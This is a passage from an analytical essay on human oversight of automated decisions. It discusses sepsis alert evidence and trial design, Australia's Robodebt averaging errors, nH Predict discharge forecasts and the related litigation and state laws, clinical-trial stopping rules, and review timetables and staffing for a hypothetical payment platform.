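In *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) showed how easily such a comparison can go wrong. They took records of more than 650,000 emergency visits and replaced the alerts with imaginary ones, timed by coin flips. They assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above a low cut-off to a "prompt" group and everyone else to a "slow" group. The comparison included only patients with sepsis who got antibiotics within a day after the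 imaginary alert.

| | Deaths, "prompt" group | Deaths, "slow" group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set of hospital records | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Second set of hospital records | 3.6% | 5.1% |

A coin flip can't have caused the difference in survival between the groups. The difference arose because doctors had already started investigating the patients in the "prompt" group, who also got antibiotics sooner. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity didn't remove the difference, but adjusting for whether the patient had a lactate result did.

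The experiment shows that this type of comparison can produce a gap even when there is no real effect. It doesn't show how much of the TREWS result arose that way, since Nemati and colleagues chose a sorting rule that they expected to bias the comparison. Two of them had co-founded a company, Healcisio, and Shashikumar worked on COMPOSER, a rival to TREWS. Their argument doesn't depend on their motives, though, and their call for randomised trials applies equally to COMPOSER.

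Research on prompt sepsis care in general has the same problem. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports a death rate of 11.9% among patients whose treatment met an American standard for early care and 16.1% among those whose treatment didn't. But the patients whose care fell short were harder to diagnose, with fever less often and confusion more often, and the difference in death rates was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

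TREWS has since received regulatory clearance. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis flagging device from Bayesian Health, which sells the technology, on 30 April 2026. The agency found it "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which does not prove that it prevents deaths. RegDataLab's *510(k) K250680* (2026) adds that devices of this type are for use alongside other information, not as the sole basis for assessing a patient.

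Publicity for the clearance overstated the evidence. 24x7's *FDA approves AI early warning system hospital sepsis detection* repeats a Johns Hopkins statement that the system "has reduced hospital deaths by nearly 20%", although the 2022 study found only an association. The company also says the system is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. According to Healthcare Dive, the device's inputs include laboratory measurements, procedures and medications, all of which can reflect a doctor's suspicion. Evaluating the device on scores from before the first order that signals suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's model, would test this claim.

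### A trial that would isolate the value of time

A sepsis alert helps only if it arrives before staff recognize the sepsis themselves, is right often enough for them to take it seriously, and leads to useful treatment they would otherwise have given later or not at all. Epic's first model failed the first condition in Michigan. The second version seems to meet it but produces many false alarms. SCREEN's alerts changed what staff did, with both good and bad results.

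A small randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Ohio, came close to the right design. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that in 2019 the hospital showed Epic's alerts for 285 emergency patients and silenced them for 313 others. Both groups came in over the same months, so differences in timing couldn't distort the comparison. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics sooner.

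This must have been the first version of the model, the one that failed in Michigan. The alerts may have worked because they also went to pharmacists, who could prepare the drugs without waiting for the doctor to tell them, so even a late alert could be new information to someone. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that the hospital ended the trial early because the new workflow was so effective, and turned on the alerts for everyone. Trials stopped early because of good results tend to overestimate the benefit, and 598 patients are too few to show a modest effect on deaths.

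A larger trial could randomly assign each flagged patient to an immediate alert, the same alert three hours later, or no visible alert. Comparing outcomes in the first two groups would show the effect of alerting three hours earlier, and comparing the last two would show whether a late alert is still useful. The software should not use test orders or treatments as inputs, and clinicians should regularly record whether they suspect sepsis, so that researchers can tell which alerts came before clinicians suspected it.

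The other two conditions need their own comparisons. The researchers could randomly give some hospitals a strict threshold and others a loose one, to see whether staff respond better when more of the alerts are right. They could also send a nurse to the bedside within 30 minutes for a random half of the visible alerts. If outcomes improved only with the visit, the alert alone wouldn't be enough. The main outcome should be death within 90 days, in or out of hospital.

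If 8% of flagged patients normally die, such a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each of the three timing groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. With 15% of admissions flagged, that means more than 200,000 admissions, and the comparisons between hospitals would probably need more.

Delaying the alerts would be the hardest part to justify, because the software would have flagged a patient and the doctor wouldn't yet know. The hospital could release an alert immediately if the patient's score became very high. That would protect the sickest patients, but it would also exclude from the comparison the people for whom a three-hour delay may matter most.

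## Who holds the data and the final decision

A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, read the chart, and order treatment or dismiss the alert. Reviewers elsewhere often can't do all of that, because other people control part of the process. The four powers that matter most are collecting further facts, seeing the full record, changing the decision, and setting the rules the organisation uses to judge its reviewers.

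On the payment platform, the reviewer who phoned the shops restored 57 of the 60 honest ones. If the platform required shopkeepers to send proof within a week, and only half of the honest ones managed it, she could restore at most 30, a catch rate of 50%, which is too low to justify suspending first. If she saw only a risk score, she wouldn't know which payment to ask about when she phoned. If she could only make recommendations, somebody who had never spoken to the shopkeeper would decide. And if the platform marked her down for lifting more than 10% of suspensions, she would have a reason to stop after lifting 20 of the 200, a third of the errors, whatever the shopkeepers told her.

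### Robodebt and the missing payslips

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's method of averaging income was inaccurate and unlawful.

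The law based each benefit payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight. The tax records showed only a total for a longer period, often a whole year, so the department divided the total evenly across the fortnights. According to the Commission's account, which barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, the department raised a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid. It then deducted money from the person's current benefits or required repayments. People who didn't respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

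This example, with simplified benefit rules, shows how averaging creates a false debt. A woman works for the first half of the year at A$1,500 a fortnight, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

| Per fortnight | First half, working | Second half, on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
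| Actual earnings | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$300 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$3,900, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. A man on benefits all year who earned A$3,900 in one fortnight and didn't report it would have average earnings of A$150 a fortnight. The calculation would show no debt, although he wasn't entitled to the A$500 in benefits he received for the fortnight he worked.

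Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed income averaging for the Commission. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that the method assumes steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially badly affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. These people often need benefits for part of a year, so the errors fell heavily on the group the department was checking. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* notes that Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017.

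A letter from the woman's former employer giving the date she stopped work would have cleared her. Before Robodebt, the department's officers could get such evidence themselves. They examined the file, contacted the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers, according to passages from the Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the income figure or face an automatic debt, possibly with a 10% penalty, which would add A$390 in the woman's case.

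Many people couldn't easily do this. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which the department had the power to demand itself. The missing facts already existed, unlike the result of a pending blood test or next week's payments, but the department had stopped asking for them. Unless the woman sent something better, even a careful official reviewing her debt would have seen only the averaged figure.

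The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Compensation has come in two rounds. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth A$112 million, including legal costs. The government also agreed not to pursue certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

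SBS reports that that settlement didn't take account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, so the claimants had settled without seeing the full record. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments from mid-2028, 13 years after the first pilots.

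### nH Predict and the discharge date

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the public health insurance for older people. Several have hired a company called naviHealth to manage patients' care after they leave the hospital, including nursing home stays. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

The company's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. In *Finalist*, a collection of their reporting for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder for whom it predicted a 16.6-day stay. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet by herself.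 More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

The estimate is effectively an early decision. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told Ross and Herman that nobody can know at admission what will happen to a patient later. A fall, an infection or a slow recovery can make the estimate wrong, and the people who visit the patient are most likely to notice.

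At naviHealth, case managers, who are nurses or therapists, assemble the medical records, run the software and either approve a longer stay or refer the case to one of the company's doctors. Only a doctor can refuse a longer stay. The case manager knows the patient, but the doctor deciding a referred case has probably never met them. When staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A manager told Ross and Herman that the company's doctors are trained to read every document.

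Internal documents show that naviHealth judged the case managers by how closely the total length of their patients' stays matched nH Predict's projections. The allowed difference was 3% in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her partly for missing this target. It also faulted her for late paperwork.

A case manager with 27 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, would have a total of 4.6 spare days to share among them. In a case reported to the Senate, a patient forecast to stay 13.2 days needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. If he were one of the 27, he would use up all the spare days, and the other 26 would still have to leave a combined total of about 11 days early.

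Even with accurate forecasts, a case manager would often exceed a 1% limit by chance. If patients' stays typically differ from the forecast by about eight days, she would exceed it about 46% of the time with 27 patients and about 32% of the time with 500. She could reliably meet the limit only by influencing when patients leave.

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and never applied to an individual patient's care. Across a company's many thousands of patients, chance differences would nearly cancel out, so a 1% limit would be a reasonable check on the forecasts. But the documents also listed the target among one employee's performance goals and recorded a group of case managers' monthly results against it.

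In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies using nH Predict to refuse care. It says its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool, while case managers use it to plan for discharge and to help schedule their reviews of a patient's progress. The company employs about 1,500 case managers for continuing stays and 122 doctors.

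Setting the review date gives the software some influence over coverage even if no doctor sees the forecast. A patient reviewed on day 15 can lose coverage ten days earlier than one reviewed on day 25. This would do little harm if the tool chose only the date and the doctor had full, current notes. The more serious allegation is that staff felt pressure to end coverage on the date the software set.

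### The lawsuit and the state laws

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Federal law overrode most of their claims, and the surviving claims are about contract. The insurer's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide, and the court must determine whether the insurer kept that promise. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the human review it included.

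The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and design, on how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. In a dispute over who made the decisions, staff incentives may be more revealing than the code.

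The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because the insurer started using both at the same time, it's unclear how much of the increase came from the software's forecasts and how much from a stricter contractor.

The court hasn't yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgement. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Magistrate Judge Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

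Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 on who may deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Becker's Payer's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more passed in 2026. The laws differ in how much they require of the human reviewer.

Nebraska's law only prevents an insurer from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal. Arizona's law requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgement. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", as the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* explains. Since July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to do the first review of a request, but a qualified reviewer must make any refusal on medical grounds, the National Law Review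 reports. Washington reserves such refusals for licensed professionals and collects annual reports on those made with AI. Utah will require independent judgement from January 2027, and insurers there will have to publish their approval and refusal rates, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

A rule that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a decision is weak, because any signature from a doctor may satisfy it. An Oklahoma bill had the same weakness: it required a qualified person to review each decision but, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), let that person rely on the AI's output. Independent judgement is a better standard, though it is hard to prove. Published refusal rates help outsiders see whether doctors ever disagree with the software.

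None of these provisions limits the targets an insurer can set for its staff. UnitedHealth already says that only doctors refuse care, so a law requiring that might change little. State rules probably wouldn't protect most nH Predict patients, because federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and the agency told Ross and Herman that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending payment.

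The state laws may not last either. A December 2025 executive order is meant to override most state regulation of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. Congress was also considering AI legislation in May 2026, when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*.

### How clinical trials divide the powers

A large clinical trial also produces evidence gradually, and someone has to decide whether to stop it early. Waiting too long may leave patients on a harmful drug or deny them a good one, but stopping too soon may mean acting on a chance result.

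The hospitals in a clinical trial collect the data. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, sees how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. The company or agency paying for the trial, called the sponsor, normally doesn't see that comparison, and neither do the doctors treating the patients. If the doctors knew one group seemed to be doing better, they might enrol different patients or treat them differently. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

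The trial's rules say in advance when the committee will look and how strong the evidence must be, because repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a drug does nothing and the statisticians use the usual test, which wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If they run it several times as results come in, and would stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm is:

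| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five tests on separate groups of patients would give a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of at least one false positive. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

A stopping boundary corrects for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Two common ones take their names from the statisticians who devised them. For five looks, they require these p-values, where the p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug does nothing:

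| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary comes from the formula

z = 2.04 × √(5 / k)

where k is the number of the look and z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test needs a z of 1.96. The first of five looks needs 4.56 and the last needs 2.04, so the trial rarely stops on early results but loses little by having looked. The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early and harder to show an effect at the end.

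Payment software that rescores accounts has the same problem. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts each hour. If the hourly scores were unrelated, it could flag about 21% of those accounts at least once in a day. The scores are related, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

Repeated refusals of care work in a similar way. Ross and Herman describe Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery in a nursing home in July 2022. His wife won appeals against two attempts to end payment for his stay, but a third came a few days later, and she lost that appeal. The day after he got home, he went back to hospital, where doctors treated him for meningitis. If each wrongful refusal has a 20% chance of being upheld on appeal, the chance that at least one of three will be upheld is 49%. An insurer could reduce that risk by agreeing not to issue another refusal unless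 the patient's condition has changed.

Although a trial sponsor has the final decision and a financial interest in the result, it can't easily shape the evidence, because other people collect the data and the committee sees it first. The stopping rules are also written before the results exist, and ethics committees and regulators can question a sponsor that ignores a recommendation. NaviHealth's doctors also had the final decision, but the company controlled most of the rest of the process.

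Trial committees can still recommend the wrong thing. In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis of results up to 26 December 2018 found that they were unlikely to succeed. More results had arrived before the trials were stopped, and in October 2019 Biogen announced that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The committee's independence had protected the analysis from pressure, but the analysis still lacked results from patients who hadn't finished treatment.

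### Keeping the record as it stood

A reviewer has to use the results available at the time of the analysis to judge whether stopping those trials was reasonable, but should use all the results to judge whether the drug works. Many organisations can answer only the second kind of question because they overwrite old files as new facts arrive.

The payment platform could avoid this by storing two times for every fact: when it happened and when the platform learned it.

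| Fact | When it happened | When the platform learned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop starts a clearance sale | 3 March, 8:00 | 3 March, 11:30, by phone |
| Unusually large payment | 3 March, 8:40 | 3 March, 8:41 |
| Software suspends the shop | 3 March, 9:00 | 3 March, 9:00 |
| Reviewer lifts the suspension | 3 March, 12:00 | 3 March, 12:00 |
| The large payment came from a stolen card | 3 March, 8:40 | 24 March, from the bank |

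An auditor who sees only the final file may conclude that the reviewer ignored a stolen card, though she couldn't have known about it at noon. If the platform blames her anyway, she and her colleagues will learn to leave shops suspended. It would also be a mistake to credit the software with detecting the stolen card, since its only evidence was a large payment.

Mixing the two records also makes tests of the software unreliable, as doctors' orders did with Epic's first sepsis model. A fraud model trained on completed files could learn from the bank's letter of 24 March, which will not be available in the first hour.

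A useful record made at the time of a decision includes the software's version, its score and cut-off, which facts were missing, what the reviewer saw on her screen, and her reasons. The child-protection hotline study depended on a record of the scores staff had seen, because a corrected database alone would have hidden the fault. Colorado's new law on insurers refers to a process for keeping enough audit information to show compliance with part of the law.

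Reviewers should still consider facts that arrive after a decision when deciding whether it should stand. If the owner of a suspended shop sends an invoice that explains the odd payment, the reviewer should act on it immediately, even though the original suspension was reasonable. The record of what was known at the time is for judging the original decision, and doesn't justify keeping a suspension that turns out to be wrong.

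### Independence and its costs

The case for independent control is strongest where the organisation gains from its own errors. A 2022 paper by UnitedHealth executives reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive, and Ross and Herman note that for decades many made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. The nursing home's staff know the patient best, but their employer earns more if the patient stays. Neither side is an obvious choice to decide a disputed case alone.

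Outside reviewers make mistakes too. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the care of Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg and couldn't stand on it, an independent reviewer upheld the refusal. A judge reversed it in November 2020, about three months after payment stopped, when the bill had reached almost $40,000. Federal records show that patients or their nursing homes eventually win most appeals over skilled nursing care. But The Hospitalist reports that, according to the lawsuit, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that is right, a system that corrects errors only on appeal will miss most of them.

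Independence therefore seems to matter less for the first decision on a case than for the rules behind it and the checks on it. The person who decides needs to be able to visit the patient or phone the shop, and an outside body would seldom have enough staff to do that within an hour. A committee that meets every few months can still set limits on staff targets, examine random cases and see the error rates before management does. If it tests those rates every month, it should use a stopping boundary, which accounts for repeated testing, or it will eventually raise a false alarm.

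Privacy limits how much any of these people should see. Under Robodebt, the department asked people for bank statements, which show where they shop and whom they pay, when it needed only their earnings in certain fortnights. Asking employers would have revealed less about people's spending, but employers might have learned that a former worker was claiming benefits. The official could ask the person which route they prefer and request only the dates and amounts in dispute. An independent auditor can often work with records without names, but someone must be able to trace a wrongful decision to the person it affected.

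Whoever collects the facts should also bear the consequences of not finding them. Under Robodebt, a missing payslip counted against the recipient. A rule requiring the department to cancel any debt it couldn't confirm with an employer would have given it a reason to ask, though some people who had been overpaid would have kept the money. On the payment platform, the equivalent rule would lift a suspension if the reviewer didn't phone in time. This would help honest shopkeepers but also let fraudsters back in whenever the queue grew too long.

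## How review stages are laid out

A platform that divides its review into stages must decide what starts each stage, who does the work, what they see, how long they have, and what happens to the account if they run out of time. For example, it could lift a suspension when the reviewer is late.

### One suspended shop

The payment platform could use a timetable like this one. The deadlines are invented.

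| Stage | What starts it | Who acts, and on what | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check | New payments | Software, on the first hour's record | One hour | Account stays open |
| Provisional limit | A flag | Software suspends the account and tells the owner why | At once | Account stays open |
| First review | Every suspension | A reviewer, on the record and a phone call | 24 hours | Suspension lapses |
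| New evidence | An invoice or bank report arrives | Software adds it to the file and alerts a second reviewer | One hour | A supervisor gets the alert |
| Second review | New evidence after a confirmed suspension | A different reviewer, on the updated file without the first reviewer's conclusion | 24 hours | Shop can sell again, but payouts stay on hold |
| Appeal | The owner objects | Someone outside the fraud team, on the full file and the owner's account of events | Five days | Suspension stands, but the platform pays for each late day if the owner wins |
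| Restoration | A decision to lift, or a lapse | Payments staff reopen the account and release the money | One hour | Software reopens it |

At nine on Monday morning, the software suspends a garden shop's account after an unusually large payment and a rush of new customers. The owner gets a message with the reason and a phone number. At three, the first reviewer reads the record, thinks it looks like fraud and phones the shop. Nobody answers, so she confirms the suspension. On Tuesday at ten, the owner sends the invoice for the large order and a leaflet for her clearance sale. A second reviewer checks both, speaks to the owner and lifts the suspension at one o'clock. By two, the shop can take payments again. The staff who reopen the account also mark the large payment as explained, because otherwise the next hourly check could suspend the account again.

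If the second reviewer had confirmed the suspension, she could have appealed to someone outside the fraud team, but that person would still work for the platform. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) aims, among other things, to promote human oversight of the software that manages people who work through apps, such as Uber drivers. According to the National Law Review, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so software couldn't impose the provisional limit in the table on a driver. The company must also answer a challenge in writing within two weeks. Unless the worker is an independent contractor, the company must give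 written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

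### When a deadline passes

If a review is late, the restriction can either lapse or stand until someone decides. For a suspended account with a 70% chance of fraud, where either kind of uncorrected error costs €1,000, the expected cost is €700 if the suspension lapses and €300 if it stands. When both errors cost the same, letting the suspension stand is better for any account that is more likely fraudulent than honest. For this account, letting it lapse becomes better if a wrongful suspension costs more than about €2,300, which a long closure easily could.

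The two rules also put the risk on different people. If suspensions stand, an honest shopkeeper loses money during the delay but can't hire another reviewer to shorten it. The platform loses little, so it has little reason to hurry. If suspensions lapse, victims of fraud lose money, as does the platform when it has to refund them, which gives it a reason to employ enough staff. But managers might also press reviewers to confirm whatever is about to expire, and thieves could open so many suspicious accounts that reviewers can't keep up.

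The timetable applies a different rule at each stage when a review of a shop's suspension is late. If the first review is late, the suspension lapses, because no person has looked at the case. If the review of new evidence is late, the shop can sell but not withdraw money, since otherwise a thief could send a fake invoice and wait for the deadline to pass. If the appeal review is late, the suspension stands, because a reviewer has already confirmed it. If first reviewers are right 95% of the time, they confirm 136 of 200 suspensions, and only three of those 136 shops are honest.

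### Seven reviewers or four

The platform can work out in advance whether it has enough staff to meet its deadlines. Suppose it flags 200 accounts a day and reviewers, with practice, have cut the average review from 15 minutes to 12. The reviews then take 40 hours a day. A reviewer with six productive hours clears 30 cases a day, so the platform needs seven reviewers. With only four, it would clear 120 cases a day and the backlog would grow by 80.

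| End of day | Cases waiting | Wait for the next case, in working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 160 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 800 | 6.7 |

If the platform promises a decision within one working day and takes the oldest cases first, every case that arrives after the middle of the second day will be decided late. Taking the newest cases first would hide the problem, because the platform could truthfully report that it decides 60% of cases within a day while the other 80 cases a day never reach a reviewer.

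If unreviewed suspensions lapsed after a day, about 80 would lapse each day, 56 of them on fraudulent accounts. If they stayed in place, about 120 honest shops would be closed and waiting for review after five days.

A backlog can take much longer to clear than to build up. Three more reviewers would raise daily capacity to 210 cases, only ten more than arrive each day, so clearing a backlog of 400 would take 40 working days. With ten reviewers in total, it would take four days. Four reviewers could handle 200 cases a day if they spent about seven minutes on each, but they would probably drop the phone call first. Barot cites research in which people who had very little time to decide followed the algorithm closely.

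The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, says organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests a fallback, such as switching to manual processing, in case reviewers find a serious fault in the system. A platform could also prepare a fallback for an overloaded queue. Once 120 cases are waiting, the next one will wait a full day, so the software could then hold individual payments instead of suspending accounts. The deferral rule could help reviewers choose which waiting cases to take first.

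### Automatic review or review on request

Under the timetable, every suspension goes to a reviewer. UK law would generally let the platform review only the suspensions that owners challenge, which would need fewer staff. Professional sport gives some idea of how many errors would then go uncorrected, because cameras show whether a decision was right even when nobody asks for a review.

Since 2006, players at many tennis tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that locates the ball's bounce with an average error of 3.6 mm. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied the system's first years. Among wrong calls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of the "in" calls and 21.6% of the "out" calls. Players were allowed only two or three unsuccessful challenges per set,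 but they rarely used them all.

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system for balls and strikes in 2026. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls, but players left many other wrong calls unchallenged.

At the tennis rates, review on request would restore between 13 and 20 of the payment platform's 60 honest shops. Even in the simplest comparison, acting at once was worthwhile only if reviewers restored at least 25. A shopkeeper who has lost her income has more reason to object than a player who has lost a point, but she may not know why the software flagged her shop, whereas the player can see where the ball landed.

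Requests still help find errors, as the baseball figure suggests. The platform could review every suspension and move a case up the queue when the owner objects, though that would favour owners who complain quickly.

### How umpires changed under review

Almog and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the prospect of correction changed the umpires' calls. They compared 109 matches played before players could challenge calls and 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both periods, so the researchers could judge every call by the same standard.

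For balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, although that fall, taken alone, could be due to chance.

The umpires seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls, probably because these are more awkward to correct. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and a player may dispute that decision too. Reversing an "in" call usually just settles the point.

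The next table covers all balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umpires' errors without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Umpires' errors with review | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Errors that challenges corrected | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Errors left | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Umpires showed no sign of becoming careless because a machine could correct them. Their total errors fell from 13.9 to 12.5 per 100 close calls, though the fall could be due to chance after adjustment for differences between the matches.

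A forecast that assumed the umpires wouldn't change would have predicted 10.2 remaining errors per 100 calls, but only 9.0 remained. But if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the same forecast would have overestimated the value of review.

Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed both with and without it, the shift was smaller and could be due to chance. But they also found that, within matches, umpires' next close calls after a public reversal moved away from the mistake Hawk-Eye had just corrected. Lee and colleagues saw a similar adjustment in baseball, but could no longer detect it at the start of the umpire's next game.

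On the payment platform, people review a machine's decisions, the reverse of the arrangement in both sports. The software has no reputation to protect, and its decisions won't shift unless somebody retrains it or changes its settings. The tennis result is more relevant to the people involved in the first decision, such as the engineers who set the cut-off. They may notice that appeals come from honest owners and not from undetected thieves. They could reduce reversals by flagging fewer accounts, and the additional thieves they missed would go unnoticed.

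The first reviewer's position is closer to the umpire's, because a colleague may reverse her decision. If reinstating a thief's shop leads to an investigation, but keeping an honest one closed leads only to a quiet correction, she may learn to confirm suspensions. The platform should measure both kinds of error before and after it adds a second reviewer.

The effect could be weaker with a second human reviewer than in tennis. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best where the system that reviews people is highly accurate. A second reviewer makes more mistakes than Hawk-Eye, so the first reviewer can reasonably think the mistake was her colleague's.

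### A first judgement before the machine's answer

The first reviewer could record her own view before seeing the software's risk score and reasons, although she would already know that the software had flagged the account.

Experiments on anchoring suggest that a reviewer would be more independent if she judged a case before seeing the system's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making a judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

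Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer doesn't always improve the final decision. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, and the others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing its answer, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers immediately did slightly better.

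Recording a diagnosis first didn't add time to the task, which matters to a platform with a long queue. The argument for this order is also stronger on the platform, where 30% of the flags are wrong.

Confidence seems to affect whether people change their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when least confident and 35.9% when most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

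A reviewer who has taken a position based on Monday's record may be slow to change her mind when an invoice arrives on Tuesday, so the timetable sends new evidence to a different person. A reviewer who disagrees with the software also has good reason to look for more facts. Barot discusses a study which concluded that people have the most to gain from advice that contradicts their own view.

### A separate second reviewer

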